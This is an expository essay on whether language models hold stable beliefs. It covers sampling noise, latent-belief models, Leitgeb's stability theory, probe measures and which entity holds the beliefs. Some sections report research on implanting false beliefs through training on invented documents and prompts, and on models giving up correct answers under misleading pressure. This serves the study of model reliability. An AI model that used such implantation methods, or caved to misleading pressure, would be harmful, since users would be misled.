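If a person picks one of two options with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Answers would differ at a rate of 23% if everyone picked their favoured option about 87% of the time. Jenke and King attribute much of this variation to randomness in human decisions themselves.

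Jenke and King tested this by telling respondents what to believe. In one experiment, respondents learned that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and then voted for four offices. The best strategy was to choose A every time, but 45% of respondents mixed their votes. Across eight such experiments, an average of 50.5% did so. Jenke and King point to probability matching, the well-documented tendency of people and other animals to choose an option about as often as it is likely to be right.

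Keeling and Street objected that a person who is 95% sure of an answer does not give a different one 5% of the time. Probability matching suggests that people sometimes do vary their answers in a similar way, at least when little is at stake. The voting experiments are not conclusive, because a respondent who gives A three of her four votes may be spreading them on purpose, as an investor spreads risk, rather than choosing at random.

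### Judgments as random draws

The psychologist Edward Vul and colleagues have proposed that human judgments are draws from a stable distribution. On this hypothesis, someone who estimates the length of the Danube draws a figure from the range of lengths she finds plausible, rather than retrieving a stored one. She is more likely to draw the lengths that seem more plausible to her. A month later she may give a different figure even though she has learned and forgotten nothing about the river. Her two errors should partly cancel, so the average of her guesses should tend to be closer to the truth than either guess alone.

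If this is right, people answer some questions much as a language model does at a temperature of 1. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports a more specific resemblance. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probability of various events, such as rain on a randomly chosen day in England in 2025, and repeated each question five times at a temperature of 1. Like people's answers, the models' answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. The larger models' answers varied less.

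Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. Suppose that a person's mind represents the chance of rain as θ. To produce an estimate, it draws N imaginary days, counts the rainy ones, and combines the count with a prior expectation that pulls estimates towards 0.5. If β is the strength of this expectation, repeated estimates have

mean = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

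variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

With ten imaginary days and a β of 1, the estimates average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.13 when θ is 0.5, and 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.08 when θ is 0.9. The estimates vary in both cases even though θ is fixed.

A model's probability estimates can also contradict one another. The probability that a day is rainy or cold must equal the probability that it is rainy plus the probability that it is cold but not rainy. In this example, the two separate estimates add up to 0.083 more than the combined one on average, because the prior expectation raises the sum of two estimates more than it raises a single estimate. All four models deviated in this way. Under this theory, coherent underlying probabilities can produce judgments that break the rules of probability.

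The upside-down U is weak evidence that models work this way. Numbers between 0 and 1 that average close to 0 or 1 cannot vary much, so many noisy processes would produce a similar curve. The models also replied with only a number, without writing anything like a count of imaginary days. Zhu and Griffiths connect next-word prediction to the theory with a mathematical argument, but they acknowledge that its main assumption may not hold for individual tokens.

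Newer models are still somewhat incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) searches models' forecasts about shares for combinations of bets that would make a profit whatever happened, which coherent forecasts would not allow. The forecasts of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1% of the money staked in 48 of 100 cases, and of at least 1% in six. Rounding cannot explain inconsistencies of this size, but random variation around coherent beliefs might explain some of them.

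### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder devised a test for whether a model's varying answers reflect a steady belief. They treat the belief as latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly and each answer reflects it with some error. If a model has such a belief about a case, we should be able to use a single number to predict its answers to many different prompts about that case.

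Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on three kinds of cases, each involving a yes-or-no fact that the prompt did not reveal. In the first, the fact was whether a patient from a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it was whether a player in a recorded game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, whom most of the other players were trying to identify. In the third, it was whether the average result of a social science experiment was higher under condition A than under condition B. They used 500 cases of each kind and gave each model 16 prompts per case, at a temperature of 1.

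Three of the prompts ask how likely the fact is, one for a number between 0 and 1, one for a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice among five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. For a kidney patient, one of these simply asks whether to recommend screening. Four tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%. Four offer a bet that the patient has the disease. The last four specify how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

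The numbers in these prompts all lead to the same threshold. A bet that wins nine points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness is above 10%. Screening is also worthwhile above 10% if a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. A model that aims for the best average result should therefore decide the same way in all three versions.

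Let z be the model's degree of belief that the fact is true. For yes-or-no prompt j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = αⱼ + βⱼ ln[z / (1 − z)]

The slope βⱼ, which must be positive, determines how sharply the answers respond to the belief. Together, αⱼ and βⱼ set the threshold, which is the belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. When the prompt asks for a probability, the answer a follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1:

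a ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The average answer is then z, with variance z(1 − z)/(φ + 1), so answers vary less when φ is larger. The variance is greatest at z = 0.5, so the formula has Zhu and Griffiths' upside-down U built in.

All cases of the same kind share the same α, β and φ, and all 16 prompts about a case share the same z. The test is demanding because this one number per patient has to account for the model's estimates, screening decisions and bets.

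### A fixed belief of 0.55

Suppose a prompt has a threshold of 0.5 and a slope of 4. Then α is 0, and the odds of "yes" equal the odds of the belief raised to the fourth power. A belief of 0.55 has odds of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Raised to the fourth power, this is 2.23, so the model answers "yes" 2.23/3.23 of the time, or 69%. Two separate conversations would give different answers 43% of the time, even though the belief is 0.55 in both. A belief of 0.9 has odds of 9, and 9⁴ is 6,561, so the model would answer "no" about once in 6,562 conversations.

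The table shows how often a model would answer "yes" with the same threshold and other slopes.

| Fixed belief | Slope of 1 | Slope of 4 | Slope of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 69% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a slope of 1, the frequency of "yes" equals the belief, which is called probability matching. With a very steep slope, the model nearly always states its best guess. Someone who sees 69% "yes" cannot work out the belief without knowing the slope, since the belief could be 0.69 with a slope of 1 or 0.55 with a slope of 4.

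How much the answers vary also depends on the threshold. Suppose a model should recommend screening for patients whose probability of disease is at least 10%, and that its threshold is exactly 0.10 and its slope is again 4. With a fixed belief of 0.11, it would recommend screening about 60% of the time. If asked whether the patient probably has the disease, with a threshold of 0.5 and the same slope, it would say "no" more than 99.9% of the time. Its recommendation varies because 0.11 is so close to the screening threshold, even though its belief about the patient is steady and fairly firm.

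Premise 4 is therefore false if "stable belief" includes a steady credence, but a weaker version may be true. If the slope is steep and the belief is far from the threshold, the answers should hardly vary. Frequent changes would then be evidence that the model has no strong belief on the question, though they would not show that its credence changes.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted α, β and φ on one set of cases and tested them on other cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. In the main analysis, they predicted the 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood, and then those three answers from the 13 decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, which here means the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions ranked in the right order (0.5 is chance).

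For highly capable models, concordance ranged from 0.8 to 0.95 across the three kinds of cases, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of answering "yes" rose only weakly and noisily with the inferred belief, while the strongest models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed threshold. Neither a second latent number for each case nor more flexible curves improved the predictions.

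Smolin and Wilder also tested their formula in settings it had not been fitted on. They fitted it on two of the three versions of the decision prompts and predicted answers to the third, and did the same with the three kinds of cases. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the weaker ones.

For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, measured as the improvement over chance. For example, chance is a concordance of 0.50, so if the other answers together gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, it would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. So a capable model's stated probability can be a good measure of the number behind its decisions, even though it is a random draw. It was a much poorer measure for weak models.

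Framing also affected weak models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about screening. Such a model might call an event 60% likely and still refuse a bet that is favourable at that probability, which looks like a contradiction. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the model may base all its answers on the same latent belief but translate it differently into each format. Refusing the bet could also reflect caution about risk. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

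### Noise or a change of belief

To show that a model's belief has changed, researchers need to know how much its answers would differ from noise alone. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) calculated this for six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, and averaged five answers. Then they presented the same evidence with a decision to make, stated how bad each mistake would be, and asked for the probability again. The harm a mistake would do doesn't affect whether the student will drop out, so the probability should stay the same.

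At the temperature of 0.7 that they used, the two figures would differ a little anyway. The average difference from noise alone is approximately

√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

where σ_C is the standard deviation of repeated answers when costs are present and σ_A is the standard deviation when they are absent. If both are 0.05, noise produces an average difference of 0.044. A clearly larger difference means that the costs have shifted the stated probability. In the untrained versions of these small models, stated probabilities did shift when costs appeared, and the models also chose actions that conflicted with the probabilities they had just stated. Their inconsistency was more than random variation around a steady belief.

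Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used a different test on medical cases. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 20% chance of being ill but recommends treatment for only one. If, over many such pairs, the patients it chooses to treat turn out to be ill more often, the model fails the test, because its decisions must draw on information that its stated probabilities leave out. A model that stated probabilities and acted at random would pass, so they also required a model's actions to change systematically with its stated probabilities. The stated probabilities did leave out some relevant information, but only a little for the strongest models.

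Noise could cause part of this gap. If a stated probability varies randomly around a steady belief, and the same belief guides the decision, the decision will contain some information about the belief that the statement lacks. A model could fail this test even if its belief never changed. Inferring the belief from 16 answers, as Smolin and Wilder do, reduces the problem because the errors partly cancel.

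### Limits of the latent-belief study

Smolin and Wilder studied only yes-or-no facts. A single number cannot represent credences in Fincher, Coppola and Tarantino, so their formula would need to be extended to cover the question of who directed *Fight Club*. They also assumed that answers depend on the belief in a particular way and that a model's answers to different prompts are independent once the belief is known. In more flexible versions, they loosened the first of these assumptions but kept the second.

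Smolin and Wilder collected one answer to each prompt in each case. Their experiment therefore shows how well answers to different prompts fit together, but it does not directly test whether a fixed belief explains the variation when the same prompt is repeated. A direct test would give the model each prompt perhaps 50 times and compare how often it answers "yes" with the frequency that the fitted slope and threshold predict. The model also reasoned before answering, so some of the apparent noise may be real changes in belief during the reasoning, as their follow-up experiment suggests.

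A sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A hospital program could calculate a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, add a little random noise, and use the result to answer all 16 prompts. One latent number would predict its answers very well. An interpretationist might accept that the program has a simple belief about the patient, but most people would probably say it only has a score.

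Evidence from inside a model can show whether something like the latent number helps produce its behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence in its answers. The researchers then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Models were more likely to abstain when their earlier confidence was lower, and the relation followed the same kind of curve with a threshold that Smolin and Wilder use.

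In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern in the internal vectors that separated high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Strengthening this pattern made the model abstain less often, and reversing it made the model abstain more. So the internal state influenced the decision as well as predicting it. However, they found the pattern by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its leaning towards abstaining, so changing the pattern may have directly altered the model's tendency to abstain.

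Even a clear result of this kind would not convince the sceptic, because the hospital program's score also causes its answers. But the program cannot revise its estimate when a doctor reports a new test result, or keep to it when a patient merely insists he is well.

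## Whether beliefs hold under new information and pressure

To measure how stable a language model's beliefs are, researchers have to change something, such as the information the model has or the pressure on it, and see which beliefs stay the same.

### Leitgeb's condition

On one simple view, the Lockean thesis, believing something means giving it a probability above some threshold. This view can lead to inconsistent beliefs about lotteries. If exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win and the threshold is 0.99, you believe of each ticket that it will lose, because the probability is 0.999. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which you know is false.

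The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb worked out a solution in *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* (2012) and *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014). He requires a belief's probability to stay high under further suppositions. A proposition X is stable at a threshold r, which is at least one half, if

P(X | Y) > r for every Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above 0

where P(X | Y) is the probability of X on the supposition that Y is true. "Ticket 1 will lose" fails this condition. On the supposition that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, its probability drops from 0.999 to 0.5. Leitgeb concludes that someone whose probabilities are this even should believe only what is certain, such as that some ticket will win.

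A more probable claim can be less stable than a less probable one. In one of Leitgeb's examples, there are seven possibilities. The first three have probabilities of 0.54, 0.342 and 0.058, and the other four share the remaining 0.06. The claim that one of the first three is true has a probability of 0.94, but if the first two are ruled out, its probability falls to 0.058/0.118, or 0.49. The claim that the first or second is true starts lower, at 0.882, but it is stable at a threshold of one half, meaning that its probability stays above one half unless both are ruled out. Even if the first is ruled out, its probability is 0.342/0.46, or 0.74.

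The same arithmetic applies to a model with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in Fincher, Coppola and Tarantino. No director's probability reaches one half, so the model has no stable belief about who made *Fight Club*. But "Fincher or Coppola" has a probability of 0.75, which only falls to 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, supposing Fincher did not direct the film. By Leitgeb's condition, the model could stably believe that Tarantino was not the director. It would still name him in a quarter of conversations if its answers matched its credences.

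### Graded belief stability

Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, so a belief that fails under one supposition counts the same as one that fails under nearly all of them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, count the suppositions a belief survives. They use only propositions that the model does not reject, meaning those it believes and those on which it suspends judgement. The graded stability of a belief P is

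γ(P) = (number of propositions x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of propositions x)

where t is the model's threshold for belief and x runs over all the propositions it does not reject, except P itself.

Suppose a model believes that Oslo is in Norway, and there are 20 other propositions it does not reject. The probability of the Oslo claim stays above the threshold given any one of 17 of them and falls below it given any one of the other three, such as "Oslo is in Sweden". The belief's stability is 17/20, or 0.85. The belief that Paris is in France might have the same probability on its own but stay above the threshold given any of the 20, for a stability of 1.

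### How the probes work

Dies and colleagues use probes to estimate every probability from the model's internal vectors, so this measure requires no repeated answers. They trained a probe for each model and subject on thousands of statements labelled true, false or neither. The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They then used a separate set of labelled statements to convert the probe's raw scores into three probabilities that add up to 1.

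A new statement counts as a belief if "true" gets the highest of the three probabilities. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among these beliefs. Since "true" only has to be more probable than each of the other two options, t can be well below one half, and it ranged from 0.36 to 0.56 across models and subjects. A belief can therefore count as surviving a supposition even when its probability is too low for most people to call it a belief.

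To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and trained a second probe on them. If x was true or "neither", they gave the whole sentence P's label. If x was false, they labeled the sentence "neither". They tested every pairing of a belief with a proposition the model did not reject, about 750,000 sentences per model for city locations.

### What the measure found

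Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025. They averaged the stability of each model's beliefs, and the median of these averages was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the conditions that drugs treat and 0.74 for the definitions of words. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

A belief's probability explained a median of 46% of the variation in stability for cities, 39% for drugs and 47% for words. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, because the same propositions tended to be unusually fragile across models. The correlations between models were modest, at 0.23 to 0.31, and could partly reflect features of the sentences or the probing method that all the models shared.

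The score of 0.88 for cities is hard to interpret. Nearly all the suppositions about cities concern some other city, and learning that Surat is in India should make no difference to whether Oslo is in Norway, so an ideal reasoner would score close to 1. The lower score could mean that irrelevant statements sway the models, or that the second probe is less accurate on long, odd sentences. Dies and colleagues also estimated the probabilities of x and P jointly and calculated the conditional probability from them. This method ranked beliefs similarly but gave scores much closer to 1, so the rankings are more reliable than the scores themselves.

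To see whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then questioned its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." After each remark, they computed the probability of the model's original answer directly from its token probabilities, so sampling noise could not affect the result. They measured movement as the average size of the three changes. For example, if the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.80, 0.85 and then 0.75, the changes are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, so the movement is 0.10.

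The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in just 11 combinations. Movement includes increases in support as well as decreases, so the experiment does not show that models gave up their less stable beliefs more often.

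### Whether probes measure belief

The labels used to train the probes mark whether each statement is true, not whether the model believes it. A reading of 0.9 means roughly that 90% of statements with similar internal vectors were true. Dies and colleagues therefore treat the readings as estimates of the model's support for a statement and do not claim to observe its credences. A false statement can still count as one of the model's beliefs if its vectors resemble those of true statements, as a measure of belief should allow.

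The readings do reasonably well on coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for beliefs inside a model. At most 0.21% of the pairs in any model and subject obeyed the relevant laws of probability exactly, but the typical adjustment needed to make them do so was 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points. The standard of use is harder to meet, because the researchers did not alter the representations to see whether the model's answers changed. The only evidence linking the readings to behaviour is the small effect in the challenge experiment. A simpler kind of probe, which compares average vectors, gave less coherent probabilities and a less consistent link to behaviour.

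Because of these weaknesses, it is unwise to infer from a stability score alone that a particular model would abandon a particular belief. But the distinction between how probable a belief is and how well it holds up still stands.

### Unfamiliar statements and P-StaT

A prompt can also change a model's judgements by changing what seems to count as true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this in 16 models with a method called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). They put 100 statements that are neither true nor false before a true statement, and asked whether the true statement was true, false or neither. In some prompts the 100 statements were about invented places, drugs or words. In others they came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home, is in the Pacific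 Ocean.

The researchers counted a retraction when a model called a statement true without the extra text but not with it. Unfamiliar made-up material caused retraction rates of up to 36.3%, while familiar fiction caused far lower rates. The program always chose the most probable option, so chance did not cause the retractions. A model can thus give perfectly repeatable answers and still retract many of them after reading irrelevant made-up text. But a retraction may not always be a loss of belief, because a model that answers "neither" may have concluded from the strange examples that the whole exercise was about an invented world.

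In another version of P-StaT, which uses probes, the researchers retrained the probe with invented statements labelled as true, and up to 32.7% of judgements about true statements changed. The model and its vectors stayed the same, so this does not show that any model's beliefs changed. It does show that models represent unfamiliar inventions much as they represent facts, which might help to explain the retractions.

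### Answer drift and the martingale test

A model's own earlier answers can act as new information too. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one conversation, so each answer became part of the text for the next. Because the question had only a few options, they could compute the exact probability the model gave each one at every step.

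They tested whether these probabilities form a martingale, which is a sequence whose expected future value always equals its present value. If θₙ is the model's set of probabilities after n answers, the condition is

E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n answers] = θₙ for every n and k

The probabilities may move, but not in a predictable direction. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4. After answering A, it raises A's probability to 0.7, and after answering B, it lowers A's probability to 0.45. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.6, so the condition holds for this step. If answering B had left A's probability at 0.6, the average would have been 0.66, and merely repeating the question would have raised A's probability on average. A coherent reasoner avoids this because expecting to be more confident in A later already gives her a reason to be more confident now.

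On a common-sense question, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, violating the martingale condition, and then settled. A steady average is necessary for the condition to hold but not sufficient, because the average over many runs could stay at 0.6 while the probability rose predictably in some runs and fell predictably in others. Much of the drift disappeared when Kim and colleagues collected five answers in the ordinary way and put them in the prompt as a starting point. Training the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones also reduced the drift.

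Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures cast doubt on their suggestion that a model has a coherent "true" belief that it cannot express immediately. Without starting answers, the settled probabilities favoured the right option on 50% of common-sense questions, compared with 78% when the researchers asked the question directly. With five starting answers, the figure rose to 78%. The probabilities that a model settles on therefore depend on the answers already in the text, and may partly result from the unusual task. If the model has a true belief, its direct answer seems a better guide to it than the settled probabilities.

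### Answers that never vary until someone disagrees

Researchers can also test whether answers that don't vary across samples hold up under pressure. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it read that other AI agents favoured Jacob Palis.

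Xu and colleagues then looked for a better predictor of which answers would last. For each fact, they wrote roughly eight closely related questions and recorded how often the model got each one right. Their score multiplies the success rate on the original question by the geometric mean of the success rates on the related questions. If the model always gets the original question right, and gets three related questions right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71.

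Even among facts that a model had answered perfectly, those with higher scores lost less accuracy under pressure. In an experiment where other agents gave misleading information, the accuracy of a Qwen3 model that reasons before answering dropped by 11.3 percentage points for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 22.6 points for the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed the same pattern, with drops of 16 to 19 points for the high-scoring facts and 26 to 29 for the low-scoring ones. These drops are much smaller than the one in the initial test, so stability depends heavily on the kind of pressure.

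Changing an answer under such pressure is not always a mistake. Someone who recalled a name might reasonably defer to several colleagues who all remembered a different one. Conversely, a false belief that resisted every correction would be extremely stable. Stability in this sense is how firmly a model holds a belief, and a model that responded well to evidence would hold some beliefs less firmly than others.

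### Long debates and implanted facts

Longer conversations can change models' answers to moral questions as well as factual ones. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and whether to help with sensitive requests, had pairs of models debate these questions, then asked again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. On tasks that required acting on their positions, both models shifted by about 40%.

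Some of these shifts may be decoding noise, since the main results do not subtract the share of answers that would have changed without any debate. The safety requests were also ones the models disagreed on from the start, so the figures probably overstate how easily debate changes a model's positions in general.

Implanting a false belief gives researchers more control, because they know where it came from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one method they put a persuasive description in the prompt, and in another they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true. They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents real knowledge.

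Prompting and training both made the model use most of the claims, for example when it wrote software for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against a claim over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up. The trained model usually defended the claim and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. The model's internal representations of the claims also resembled those of real knowledge only after training. Using a claim consistently is therefore weaker evidence of belief than defending it.

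Even training did not work well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The model acted as if it believed the law in some situations and not in others, like Geraldine in Schwitzgebel's example. Researchers who gave it only physics problems to solve might have seen it use the same law every time.

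Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any false fact that appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model used the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts absent from the training, the rate of such answers rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 other facts. However, the trained model was more likely to back down when challenged than models trained on a single fact with Slocum and colleagues' method.

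Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot distinguish belief from a learned habit of going along with the prompt, especially in a version they rewarded for not mentioning the prompt, because their test measured that same behaviour. They therefore also examined the model's intermediate layers for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were no more prominent for a false fact than for a true one. This supports the idea that the trained model had stopped treating the fact as false, although it is only indirect evidence of belief.

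### Four combinations of spread and stability

The spread of a model's repeated answers and the stability of its beliefs can each be high or low.

| Spread of answers | Stability | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | A model always gives the right answer, knows the related facts, and keeps to its answer when others disagree | Documented |
| Low | Low | A model always names Viana until it reads that other agents favour Palis | Documented |
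| High | Low | A model's answers to a multiple-choice question vary, and their probabilities drift as it reads its own earlier answers | Documented for a few small models |
| High | High | A model names three directors in a 40–35–25 split and keeps the same split after a user objects | Possible, but not yet shown |

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, all the answers compared were unanimous at first, but misleading context changed some and not others. Answers with low spread can therefore be either stable or unstable.

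There is less evidence about beliefs that produce widely varying answers. The early drift that Kim and colleagues observed is enough to show instability, because repetition is an easy test and the belief still changed in a predictable direction when the model merely repeated itself. The later settling comes closest to a documented case of varied answers from a steady state, but it does not establish stability because the model faced no objection and received no new facts.

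The latent beliefs that Smolin and Wilder inferred also make such a case plausible, since a fixed belief of 0.55 would produce varied answers. To demonstrate one, researchers could ask a question 100 times in separate conversations, then another 100 times after an objection that contains no evidence, and check that the distribution of answers stays the same. They would also need to check that relevant evidence changes the distribution, because a program that ignored its input and picked names at random would pass the first test.

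## Which thing holds the belief

Premise 5 of the argument assumes that all of a model's answers come from a single believer. If each conversation had its own believer, the 40–35–25 split between Fincher, Coppola and Tarantino could be disagreement among believers, as in a poll, rather than instability in one believer.

A company can run the same model in thousands of conversations at once, so it is unclear which thing would hold the beliefs. The candidates include the trained network, the instance (the network together with the text of one conversation), and the character that the network presents to the user, such as a helpful assistant.

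### The network or the conversation

Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude's Right to Die?*, argue that if anything about a language model has beliefs and desires, its instances do. They compare two imaginary cases. In the film *Her*, one artificial agent carries on thousands of conversations at once. In the other, someone copies a brain thousands of times and puts the copies into clones, who then live separate lives.

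They think current models are more like the clones. Instances in different conversations don't share information. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, instances competed ruthlessly. Depending on the prompt, one instance may also act like a thoughtful research assistant and another like a political zealot.

These reasons are strongest when the conversations differ. Two clones who wake up in identical rooms and hear the same question are two people, but they have had no chance to form different opinions. Similarly, 100 instances that receive the same question about *Fight Club* have had no such chance.

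In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers also ties the believer to a conversation, but he claims less about its mind and attributes "quasi-beliefs" to it. According to the passages quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way. Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief, so he need not settle whether a language model really believes anything.

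Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to a thread, a series of computing steps in which each step takes over the conversation from the one before. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The network is an abstract set of numbers that doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between conversations to fit a single set of beliefs. A particular computer doesn't fit either, because successive steps of one conversation may run in different data centres and each computer serves many users. A thread also continues if the company switches to another model halfway through the conversation.

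Chalmers admits that even simple machines can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them, since someone can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon objects that an instruction to play a villain can immediately reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about the text than states of mind.

The ease of attributing quasi-beliefs is a particular problem for very short conversations. If a conversation consists only of the question about *Fight Club* and the answer "Sofia Coppola", an interpreter could say that the thread quasi-believes Coppola directed the film. The next thread would quasi-believe that Fincher did. The 100 threads would then be 100 quasi-believers who disagree, but only because the interpreter inferred each quasi-belief from a single answer. The quasi-beliefs therefore can't explain why the answers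 differ.

Beckmann and Butlin raise a different objection, about the switch between models. When a new model takes over a conversation, it reads the text from the beginning and computes its own internal states. They use an experiment on rhyme to show what can be lost. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found that it represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. A model that took over after "His hunger" would receive the text so far but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession.

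### The character

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that any beliefs belong to the character, which arises from the exchange between the user and the model. On their view, the character has beliefs if attributing them is the most efficient way to predict how the conversation will go. Their title refers to the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man named Chuck befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. Two castaways who separately predicted Wilson's moods would have no reason to agree, because they couldn't check their predictions against anything the ball did. But if two users disagree about whether a model's character will refuse a request, they can make the request and see.

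A character can be predictable without having a mind of its own, as Keeling and Street show with a game of Dungeons & Dragons. A player named Roberta plays a ruthless queen. The other player can predict the queen's actions from her wish to keep order at court, but the queen has no mind of her own, because Roberta's beliefs and wishes explain everything the queen does. They also explain what happens when Roberta drops the part to discuss the rules. Keeling and Street think a model's character is different because the network behind it has no coherent psychology, so there is no player's mind that could explain what the character does.

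The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting character is an illusion. He argues that only a written record links the steps of a conversation, and that this is too little for one mind to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the links are much richer. Through attention, the network uses the vectors it computed for earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 earlier tokens uses 64,000 connections to them. If the same model continues a conversation on another computer, it can rebuild almost exactly the same vectors from the text.

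Keeling and Street's standard for belief makes it hard to find 100 believers in 100 one-line answers. They accept that some characters are too thin to have minds. If a user writes "You are a pirate", the instruction and the model's tendency to continue text may explain the pirate talk just as well as a pirate's beliefs would. A character that has only named a film director is thinner still. Treating the 100 answers as 100 opinions requires specifying each opinion separately, whereas three probabilities and a random draw predict the whole pattern. The case for a separate believer is stronger in a long conversation, where the character refers back to what the user said and changes its behaviour after a complaint.

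Beckmann and Butlin consider two other ways to count characters. On the first, a mind is the part of a conversation in which a single character is active, so a conversation contains more than one mind if the character changes. On the second, a mind is the machinery in the network that produces a character wherever it appears, so the same helpful assistant takes part in every conversation at once. They take both views seriously, along with the view that the instance is the believer.

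They support the role of characters with a small experiment on Qwen3-32B. In a long conversation about its own experience, the model had drifted into a character that claimed to be conscious. The researchers changed the vectors stored for the model's earlier replies by about 15% along a direction linked to its usual assistant character, but left the text unchanged. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original vectors and a "language model" every time with the changed ones. In this case, the stored vectors helped keep the character in place. The result is preliminary and comes from one model.

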